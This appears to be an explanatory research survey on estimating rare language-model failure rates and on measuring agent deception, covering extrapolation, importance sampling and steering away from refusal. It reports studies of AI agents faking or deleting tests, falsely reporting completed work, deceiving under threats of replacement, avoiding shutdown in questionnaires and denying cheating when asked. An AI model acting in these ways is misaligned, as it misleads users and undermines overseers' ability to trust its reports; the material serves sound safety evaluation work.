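Measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by targeting one specific harmful sentence, because computing the probability that a model writes a given sentence takes only one pass through the model. However, that probability leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful answer.

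### Extending the tail

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large number of independent draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. In that case, the logarithm of the share of draws above a threshold falls linearly as the threshold rises.

Jones and colleagues assume that this holds for the score

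ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where p is the elicitation probability. If S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The forecast for the highest score among n inputs is the score that one input in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting this back into a probability gives a power law, −ln p_n = C × n^(1/a), where C is a constant. Because a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows, so p_n rises.

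Suppose the fitted line puts the largest elicitation probability at 10^−6 among 100 inputs and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of inputs:

| Number of inputs | Forecast of the largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
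| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 inputs once would probably see no failures, but the forecast is that a million inputs would include one that fails about once in every 15 attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote prompts intended to extract dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, up to three orders of magnitude more.

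They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
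| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is surprisingly large by comparison. If this average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

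The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the normal distribution did so 72% of the time. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

A second experiment was closer to agent behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, but by 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the evaluation set had pushed that probability above 50%. These are the cases where a developer would need a forecast. A model's choice between two written options also may not match what it would do in a real task.

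Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test of the more realistic case, in which they sampled answers and checked them for a key term. Using 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

### When the line bends

All these forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method can fail even when they do. The tail may not stay straight out to the size of the deployment, or the evaluation set may happen to contain none of the inputs that cause the worst failures.

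Suppose one input in 10,000 is an unusual kind of attack that nearly always works. An evaluation set of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing no such attacks, while a deployment with a million inputs will contain about 100. If the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary inputs, and no curve fitted to them can reveal the attack.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts from the WildChat collection that were marked as toxic. The target behavior was starting a response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast that was off by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). Random variation in the evaluation set usually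 makes this kind of forecast too high, so the consistent underestimates suggest that the tails did bend or that some kinds of prompt were missing.

Their solution is to change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version meant to change the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2.

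Making a model more predictable can also make it less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and always used the same split, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks changes that would directly raise a risk score. They also checked that training hadn't simply moved the leaks to later in the reply, where the score wouldn't detect them. In 8,064 longer replies, the original model leaked the password 388 times and the trained model never did.

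### Making failures common and correcting for it

The alternative to extrapolation is *importance sampling*. The tester draws outputs from a *proposal*, a second model that fails much more often, and weights each output to correct for the higher failure rate. In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center began a related line of work, using importance sampling over random inputs to estimate how often a model's most probable next token would be a particular rare one. Researchers have since applied the method to whole outputs for a fixed input.

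Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, let q(y) be the probability that the proposal does, and let f(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate is

μ = Σ p(y) f(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × f(y).

The second sum is an average over outputs from the proposal, so the tester can estimate it by drawing N outputs from the proposal, adding up the weights p(y)/q(y) of the failures and dividing by N. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

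Suppose a coding agent either works honestly, deletes a failing test or fakes the test's result. The original model misbehaves in 0.01% of runs. Here are two possible proposals:

| Outcome | Original model | Good proposal | Poor proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 99.99% | 50% | 49.999% |
| Deletes the test | 0.002% | 10% | 50% |
| Fakes the result | 0.008% | 40% | 0.001% |
| Weight of a deletion | | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |
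| Weight of a fake | | 0.0002 | 8 |

With the good proposal, about 500 of 1,000 runs are failures, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.01%, which is correct. A thousand runs of the original model would have a 90% chance of containing no failures.

### Why a poor proposal looks reliable

The poor proposal also fails in half of its runs, but nearly all of those failures are deletions. In 1,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that none of them fakes a result. The tester then sees about 500 deletions with identical weights and calculates a rate of 0.002%, with a 95% interval of about 0.0019% to 0.0021%. The true rate is five times higher. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single faked result with a weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.8%, which is 80 times too high. These rare overestimates make the method right on average, but a tester who runs it once will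 probably get an estimate that is far too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two requirements for a good proposal. Slightly rearranged, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

((1 + D)/r − 1) / N,

where r is the proposal's failure rate. D measures how differently the proposal and the original model distribute their failures among the possible kinds, and it is zero if the proportions are the same. To get a standard error of 10% of the true rate, the tester needs about a million runs of the original model or 100 runs of the good proposal. The poor proposal would need 6.4 million, so it is worse than no proposal at all.

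The tester can't reliably detect this from the weights, because the proposal almost never produces the failures that would reveal a large D. A worse proposal therefore makes the sample more misleading.

Importance sampling doesn't remove the grader's errors either. In the example with the good proposal, an honest run has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of honest runs, this adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate on average, which is ten times the true failure rate. But the false flags are easy to find, because their weights are about 10,000 times those of the real failures. A person can read the few flagged runs with large weights before relying on the estimate.

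### Steering a model toward harmful answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
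|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To build a proposal, they compared a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference is a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it from the activations makes the model more willing to answer. Removing more of it makes the model produce harmful answers more often, but also makes its answers less like the original model's, which increases the variation in the importance weights.

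To limit this mismatch, Angell and colleagues could mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's or let the original model take over after the first few tokens. They searched for the best combination on a tenth of the requests, then used it for all of them.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But 10,000 direct samples contain only one such failure on average, so the comparison is a weak check on the lowest rates. The comparison also excluded requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer, about a quarter of the total for Llama-3.1-8B.

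The method also produces much smaller estimates, such as a probability of 5 × 10^−12 that Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully. For the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases of that request, the estimate was 0.15%. The first estimate is too small to check by direct sampling, but there is better evidence for the effect of paraphrasing. With 100 direct samples per request, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of the most dangerous paraphrases. A very low failure rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings are safe.

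### Editing outputs and copying promising starts

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics that needs no second model. It estimates how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read.

The method starts with a finished story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favors stories with a higher reading difficulty score. After many steps, each story appears with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(λ × score), where λ sets the strength of the bias. The researchers ran the process at several strengths and combined the results to recover the original probabilities.

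With the same budget of more than 400 million tokens, this method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach. The paper gives no single figure for the samples saved. It checked the estimates against 4.2 million directly sampled stories, but few or none of those were from the far tail. Doubling the number of steps sometimes changed a far-tail estimate by nearly 100%, so those estimates are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Many of the hardest-to-read stories the method found repeated the same syllable dozens of times, which suggests that a filter could use such repetition as a simple warning sign.

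This method can get stuck if the failures look nothing like the outputs it has already found. Yang and colleagues tested it on events with known probabilities, and it never found the ones rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Their own method retrains the model's weights to create a proposal. It needs a signal that tends to rise as the failure gets nearer, but no examples of the failure itself. If the failure is an agent obtaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command.

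They tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On the smaller model, each estimate for an event rarer than 10^−7 used only 128 samples, and about 95% of these estimates were within a factor of 16 of the truth. This is the strongest check of any of the four methods here, but the events in that group were appearances of particular tokens, which are much easier to define than deception.

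In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) always sample from the original model. They pause many partly written outputs at regular points and make extra copies of those that seem likely to end in failure. Each copy gets an equal share of the original's weight. If an output with weight 1/1,000 becomes ten copies, each has weight 1/10,000, so the total doesn't change.

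For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. A version that chose what to copy using only a toxicity score did worse than direct sampling. The paper also reports that the average estimates of its best versions were within 1% to 4% of the true value, but that value was itself estimated from about a million direct samples with only 13 failures. Its 95% interval runs from about half the reported value to 1.7 times it, which is too wide to support such precision.

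### Long runs and late failures

These experiments mostly involve a single short answer, while an agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens. Long runs are a serious problem for importance sampling because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens.

A proposal that works very well for short answers can be useless for a long run. If each token's weight is equally likely to be 1.01 or 0.99, independently of the others, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 + D = 1.0001^L for failures that are L tokens long. This factor is about 1.1 for 1,000 tokens, 2.7 for 10,000, and 22,000 for 100,000.

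Letting the original model take over early solves this only if the first few tokens decide the outcome. An agent that deletes a database at step 300 may have started normally. The tester could instead steer the agent only near the dangerous step, but would need to know in advance where that step is.

Copying promising runs seems better suited to agents because the weights don't depend on the length of the text. It would estimate both how often runs reach a dangerous situation and how often they then fail, whereas resampling from one recorded prefix estimates only the second. But the tester has to copy each run's whole environment, including files and running programs, which is possible in a sandbox but not on the open internet.

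Extrapolation has a different problem, which is cost. Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but an agent can cause the same damage through too many sequences of actions to enumerate, so the tester has to sample runs. Testing 1,000 scenarios with 100 runs each at $5 a run costs $500,000, and most scenarios with elicitation probabilities well below 1% will still show no failures. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the highest, which would avoid much of this cost.

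Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to a simple agent that moves through a grid and has to avoid traps. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. The grid was small enough for them to compute the agent's expected performance exactly, which no one can do for an agent with a web browser.

### Tools and hidden probabilities

Importance sampling can be used without knowing the probability of each tool result, provided the tools respond to a given history in the same way whichever model is acting. The tools' contribution to a run's probability is then the same for both models and cancels out of p(y)/q(y). Angell and colleagues use this to extend their formula to conversations with a simulated user, but they leave the experiments to future work.

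However, steering the model doesn't make rare tool results more common. Suppose an agent's test suite times out in 1 run in 1,000, and the agent cheats only after a timeout, 1% of the time. Its overall cheating rate is 1 in 100,000. A steered model that cheats after half of all timeouts will still cheat in only 1 run in 2,000. The tester could force a timeout in every run and divide the measured cheating rate by 1,000, but only if they know that timeouts matter and how often they occur.

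Testing with a proposal also requires carrying out its harmful actions to see what follows. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can itself be dangerous, which is partly why they prefer extrapolation.

Outsiders usually can't calculate the importance weights for commercial models. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's parameters, both to steer the model and to compute token probabilities. Dorman and colleagues' editing method requires only the model's outputs, but it has to restart the model in the middle of an output, which isn't possible if the company hides part of the model's reasoning. Developers have full access to their own models, so they can make these estimates much more easily.

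One method for outsiders, from Eshra and colleagues, generates prompts from random numbers, keeps those that produce the most severe behavior, and searches for similar prompts that produce worse behavior. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a second, and 30% of those count as failures, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations, and the researchers applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

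On those two models, they measured only excessively long output, which is easy to score by degree. Cheating is often hard to score this way, because an agent that hasn't deleted a test may give no sign of how close it came to doing so. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, so the researchers say the results don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

### Failures of a kind nobody sampled

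A proposal built to produce one kind of failure can badly underestimate another. Liu and colleagues tested this by widening the definition of a toxic story after the samples had been generated. Under the original definition, the method of Angell and colleagues was off by 3%. Under the widest definition, it estimated a failure rate of 0.012% when the reference value was 0.029%, an error of 58%. The reference value is based on about 300 failures, so chance can't explain the gap. Liu and colleagues' own method, which samples from the original model, was off by between 1% and 14%, depending on the version.

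That test only lowered the threshold on a single toxicity score. For an agent, the proposal could miss an entirely different type of failure. For example, a proposal trained to delete tests may never send a misleading email, and nothing in its estimate would show that such failures were left out.

Ordinary runs don't have this blind spot if the grader recognizes every kind of failure, because each kind appears at its natural rate. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 ordinary runs of a scenario without any misbehavior, and importance sampling estimates the rate of deleted tests at one in a million. The tester can report that rate for deleted tests if the proposal covers the various ways of deleting them. For all other misbehavior in that scenario, the 95% upper bound is still one in a thousand.

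## Dishonesty that appears in some runs

Suppose an agent lies to its user in 5% of runs. It could have a small chance of lying in every situation, or it could lie every time in a few situations. It might also be so evenly balanced between lying and telling the truth in some situations that chance decides. Each case needs a different remedy, but the 5% figure isn't enough to tell them apart.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so most tests of agents count reports that contradict what the agent had already seen, such as a claim of success after an error message. Some also count failure to report a known problem.

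### Three readings of a 5% rate

Suppose an agent runs once in each of 1,000 scenarios and lies in 50 of them. Under the *general tendency* reading, the agent has a 5% chance of lying in every scenario. Under the *context* reading, it always lies in 50 scenarios that share some feature, such as a tool that fails just before a deadline, and never lies in the other 950. Under the *near-even choice* reading, it lies half the time in 100 scenarios and never in the other 900.

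The readings predict different results when the tester goes back to the same scenarios:

| Test | General tendency | Context | Near-even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the 50 scenarios that produced lies | 5% lie | All lie | 50% lie |
| Rerun the 950 scenarios that produced honest runs | 5% lie | None lie | 2.6% lie |
| Paraphrase the instructions | Little change | Little change, unless the wording is the trigger | Large changes in both directions |
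| Ask the agent whether it lied | It usually admits it | It always denies it, if the trigger is still present | Its answers vary with the wording of the question |

The last row is the least certain, because it assumes that whatever caused the lie also affects the answer to the question.

Suppose the probability that a model lies is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s measures how strongly the situation favors lying. Raising s by 1 moves a 50% probability to 73%, but it moves 5% only to 12.5% and 99% only to 99.6%. A paraphrase that changes s slightly therefore has its largest effect, in percentage points, when the probability of a lie is already near 50%.

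The intraclass correlation ρ also differs between the readings. It is 0 for the general tendency, 1 for the context reading and 0.47 for the near-even choices in this example. A real model can combine all three patterns.

### More honesty after reasoning

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind argue that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. They gave models everyday dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate wrote, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model has to recommend either the honest option or the deceptive one.

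The researchers obtained each answer in two ways. They read the probabilities of "A" and "B" immediately after the dilemma, or they first had the model reason for a set number of sentences, from 1 to 64. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and six open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

Without reasoning, the models favored honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant a greater loss. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

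The written reasoning did not fully explain the choices. Yuan and colleagues cut off Gemma 3 27B's reasoning just before it revealed a decision and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome. Gemini was right for about 97% of the texts that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception, which is close to guessing. Many of the texts listed the pros and cons of both options without favoring either.

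The researchers concluded from this and several stability tests that deception is *metastable*, meaning that a small disturbance easily turns a deceptive answer into an honest one. If so, reasoning increases honesty partly by moving the model between states until it settles in the more stable, honest one.

### Why deceptive answers flip more often

In one of their stability tests, Yuan and colleagues resampled five reasoning texts per dilemma at temperature 1, grouped the dilemmas by the first answer, and counted how often the other four answers differed. Deceptive answers flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

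This result would occur even if deception were no less stable than honesty. Let d_i be the probability of a deceptive answer in dilemma i. The chance that the first answer is deceptive and a later one honest is d_i(1 − d_i), and the chance of the reverse is the same. The expected number of flips over all dilemmas is therefore equal in both directions.

The flip *rates* differ because there are fewer deceptive answers to begin with. If D is the overall share of deceptive answers, then

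flip rate of deceptive answers / flip rate of honest answers = (1 − D)/D.

With 20% deceptive answers, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, so deceptive answers flip four times as often.

For example, suppose a model is always honest in 700 dilemmas, always deceptive in 100, and equally likely to be either in 200. It will give about 200 deceptive and 800 honest first answers. On resampling, about 50 of the deceptive answers become honest, a flip rate of 25%, and about 50 of the honest answers become deceptive, a flip rate of 6.25%. The deceptive answers flip more often even though the model doesn't favor honesty in the 200 dilemmas where its answer can change.

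The flip rates still help to choose between the three readings. Dividing the flip rate of deceptive answers by the overall share of honest answers gives 1 − ρ. In the example, this is 0.25/0.8 = 0.31, so ρ is 0.69 and most of the variation is between dilemmas.

### What the other stability tests add

The paraphrase test has much the same problem. If the original wording is one of many equivalent wordings, the original and the paraphrases are draws from the same distribution. Paraphrasing would favor honesty only if the paraphrased dilemmas produced more honest answers overall, and a higher flip rate for deceptive answers doesn't show that.

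Adding random noise to the model's internal activations changes the distribution of answers, so the flips no longer have to balance. But a noisy run can also flip because the model writes different reasoning, so the comparison needs either a control without noise or a measured rise in overall honesty. When the researchers added noise once, with no reasoning, it mostly had no significant effect. They suggest that noise has to accumulate over many tokens to have an effect.

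Part of the objection still applies to segment length. Yuan and colleagues checked which answer the model would give after each sentence of its reasoning. In equal numbers of texts that switched from honesty to deception and from deception to honesty, the model stayed with honest answers for longer segments. Using equal numbers removes the effect of having fewer deceptive outcomes. But a model that alternates between two answers has about as many segments of one as of the other, so longer honest segments largely mean that it spends more of its reasoning on the honest side. That shows a lean toward honesty, which could exist even if deception were not especially unstable.

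The interpolation test escapes the objection best. The researchers took pairs of reasoning texts that led to the same answer and blended their final internal states step by step. They then checked whether the model kept giving that answer all the way from one state to the other. They used equal numbers of honest and deceptive pairs, so the base rate doesn't matter:

| Model | Honest pairs that kept the answer | Deceptive pairs that kept the answer |
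|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% |

Two of these four models show a clear difference. With strong noise, Qwen 3 4B also kept fewer deceptive answers than honest ones, but the gap was only 8 pairs out of 192, which could easily be chance. A model may also never reach the blended states on its own.

The main finding, that reasoning increases honesty, does not depend on these flip rates. It rests on the overall share of honest answers, which was higher with reasoning than without. The stability explanation has much weaker support. The models were also recommending actions to someone else, and an agent under pressure may not do what it would recommend.

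### False reports by agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday work with simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The benchmark has 477 versions of 257 tasks, each with some kind of pressure, such as a conflicting order from a manager or a corrupted file. A model judge compares what the agent tells the user with what the agent had seen and done by then. Honestly reported failures do not count as deception.

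In one task, the agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent said so. Another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The dishonest run scored higher on task completion.

The rates for nine models ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the deceptive reports contained false claims, and most of the rest left out something important. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

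GPT-6 Astra deceived in 7 of the 405 runs with a clear verdict, or 1.7%. The judge reached no clear verdict on the other 72 runs, so the true rate could be several times higher. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive reports in 472 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% for its rate on similar tasks.

Older models hid failures far more often in a different test. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) disabled the tools that 11 agents needed to read a file. GPT-4.1 did best but failed to report the problem in 27.5% of these tasks, while Kimi K2 failed to report it in 97.5%.

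A small follow-up in AgentDecept gives some evidence about repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues chose 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived after receiving an order at the start. When they reran the tasks with the order delayed by two turns, 12 of 23 runs were deceptive, which looks like a large improvement on 24 out of 24.

But the 24 out of 24 result is guaranteed by how the tasks were selected. If the model had a 50% chance of deceiving in each of these tasks, about half the reruns would be honest even without a delay. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and rerunning the tasks with the order at the start would have solved it. The reruns do show that some tasks lead to deception much more often than others. Gemini 3.8 Flash deceived in 16% of all its runs. If that rate applied equally to every task, about 4 of the 23 reruns would have been deceptive, but 12 were.

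### One sentence that changes the rate

The effect of context is easier to see when researchers change one thing and keep the rest of the scenario fixed. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., 2026) has four agents play a game in which each chooses one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room that is and is told in the instructions that this knowledge is secret. It can get the top score either by deceiving the others or by warning them and agreeing on who goes where.

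Each of eight models played the informed agent in 49 games. The share of deceptive games ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition of deception is broad and includes staying silent, which Grok 4.6 did in most games. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another player.

The researchers then told all the players that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0%, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 100% to 18%. On the scale used earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol's change corresponds to lowering s by roughly 5 or more, which is far too large to be explained by a small nudge tipping a near-even choice. The other players seemed to press the informed agent to identify itself, which may explain much of the effect. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently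 fatal substantially changed only Claude Opus 5's rate, which fell to 76%.

In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. They wrote two versions of each of 1,532 tasks, one neutral and one with an inducement to deceive, such as a threat of replacement or a promise that nobody would check the details. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of neutral versions and 99.6% of induced ones, while Claude Opus 5 went from 58.3% to 83.3%. Adding an inducement therefore reversed which model looked more honest.

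### Does a model have a general level of honesty?

One large experiment seems to support the idea of a general tendency. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 model versions 20 short programming tasks, each under three levels of pressure. One test in every task contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass it only by cheating. Agents cheated in 64% of the 2,640 runs. The model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure together explained only 5%.

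However, all 20 tasks were short Python functions with the same kind of faulty test, so there was little difference in context to explain anything. The result shows that a model behaves consistently in one kind of situation. Comparing two models across different tests gives a very different picture:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading report under pressure (*AgentDecept*) | 0% | 15.0% |
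| Cheating on a faulty programming test (Ozer and colleagues) | 1.7% | 96.7% |
| Deception in long tasks, neutral (Xu and colleagues) | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| Deception in long tasks, with an inducement (Xu and colleagues) | 83.3% | 47.8% |
| Deception in the room game (Casey and colleagues) | 100% | 90% |
| The same game when all players know that someone is informed | 18% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 does better in the first two tests and worse in all the others. The tests use different definitions and judges, which must account for some of the variation. But the two versions of the room game use the same definition and judges, and so do the two versions of the long tasks. These results strongly suggest that a model's honesty depends on context rather than staying the same across situations.

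An agent can cheat on a programming test without lying about it. Ozer and colleagues estimate that in about half of the runs with cheating, the final report told the user that the test conflicted with the instructions.

### Honesty and deception in the same run

A per-run rate treats each run as either honest or dishonest, but an agent can be both in the same run. In *Four Bridges*, Claude Sonnet 5 was deceptive in 59% of games and mixed honest and deceptive behavior in another 24%. Counting the mixed games as deceptive would raise its rate to about 84%.

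Mixed runs became more common when the researchers pushed a model from deception toward honesty. They played the game with Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and shifted its internal activations in a direction associated with honesty:

| Strength of the shift | Deceptive games | Honest games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | |
| 0 (a weak shift) | 67% | 6% |
| 12 | 35% | 39% |
| 24 | 4% | 67% |
| 36 | 0% | 92% |

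Mixed games made up 24% of the total at a strength of 12 and 29% at a strength of 24. The model often steered another player toward the death room and then disclosed the danger later in the game. You would expect this if the model were about equally likely to mislead or disclose each time it wrote a message, since a game with many messages would then be likely to contain both.

Casey and colleagues also tested a version of the model that other researchers had trained to prefer honest answers even when someone tampers with its internal representation of the input. This version deceived in 6% of games. Both the training and the shift came from work on other kinds of dishonesty, so at least part of what makes this model deceptive seems to be shared across situations. A model can therefore have a general tendency whose effect depends heavily on context.

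The remaining 6% is only three games out of 49. They could reflect a small chance of deception in every game, or a situation that the training didn't cover. In the second case, the model could still deceive every time that situation arises, even though its average rate is low.

### Asking an agent whether it cheated

All five models in AISI's hacking exercises sometimes tried to cheat. The lowest rate over 475 runs was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The article also says that when AISI asked the models about it afterwards, most would not admit to having done anything wrong.

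AISI's own finding is weaker. The models admitted to the cheating in some cases but not in others, and they called it wrong less than half the time. A model that admits it searched for a solution but says this was allowed is not denying what it did. AISI thinks that some of these answers may come from a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

Reading the models' reasoning was not a reliable substitute, because it often did not mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

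Questioning agents can also lead them to tell new lies. In the original room game, a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge was the main basis for classifying only one of 392 runs. When all the players knew that someone was informed, it was the main basis for classifying 42 runs, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information when asked. The same change made most models more honest, so questions led some models to disclose what they knew and others to lie where they had stayed silent before.

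### Why one denial is weak evidence

Agents that haven't lied also deny lying, so a denial is weak evidence that a run was honest. Suppose an agent lies in 5% of runs and always denies lying in the other 95%. If it also denies lying in 90% of the runs where it lied, a denial lowers the probability that it lied from 5% to 4.5%. If it denies lying in only half of those runs, a denial lowers the probability to 2.6%.

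A confession is stronger evidence but not proof. Suppose the agent lies in 50 of 1,000 runs, admits half of those lies, and falsely confesses after 2% of the honest runs. It will make 25 true confessions and 19 false ones. Cooney and colleagues had to remove false confessions from the data they used to train a lie detector.

Their detector reads a model's internal activations at the moment it answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as "did you lie in the last message?" It can therefore pick up a lie even when the answer is a denial. The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, for which guessing gives 50%. They first tested models that had instructions to lie, and then 13 models that they had trained to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. The table shows median results on the two underlying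 models:

| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Activations during the original statement | 85% | 52% |
| Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |

A model judge that read the full reasoning scored 82% on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

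A detector with 65% accuracy is of little use when lies are rare. If it correctly classified 65% of dishonest runs and 65% of honest runs, then in 1,000 runs, 50 of them dishonest, it would flag about 33 dishonest runs and 333 honest ones.

A single denial is also only one sampled answer. Suppose an agent would admit a particular lie 40% of the time. Asked once, it has a 60% chance of denying the lie, but five separate answers from the same point in the transcript have only a 7.8% chance of all being denials (0.6^5). The tester should return to that point for each answer, because repeating the question in one conversation leaves the earlier denial in the transcript, where it may influence the next answer.

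If the context reading is correct and the same trigger produces both the lie and the denial, asking the agent again won't help, because it will deny the lie each time. More answers from the same transcript are also weak evidence about other runs, as Anthropic noted when it questioned Mythos 5.

Asking a model about its behavior in general works even less well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models predict they would do in situations described abstractly with what they actually do. When the models answered directly, the average correlation was 0.04, and they understated harmful behavior. Asking them which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior raised the correlation to 0.22. Asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, which means that much of what the models got right was probably not specific to themselves.

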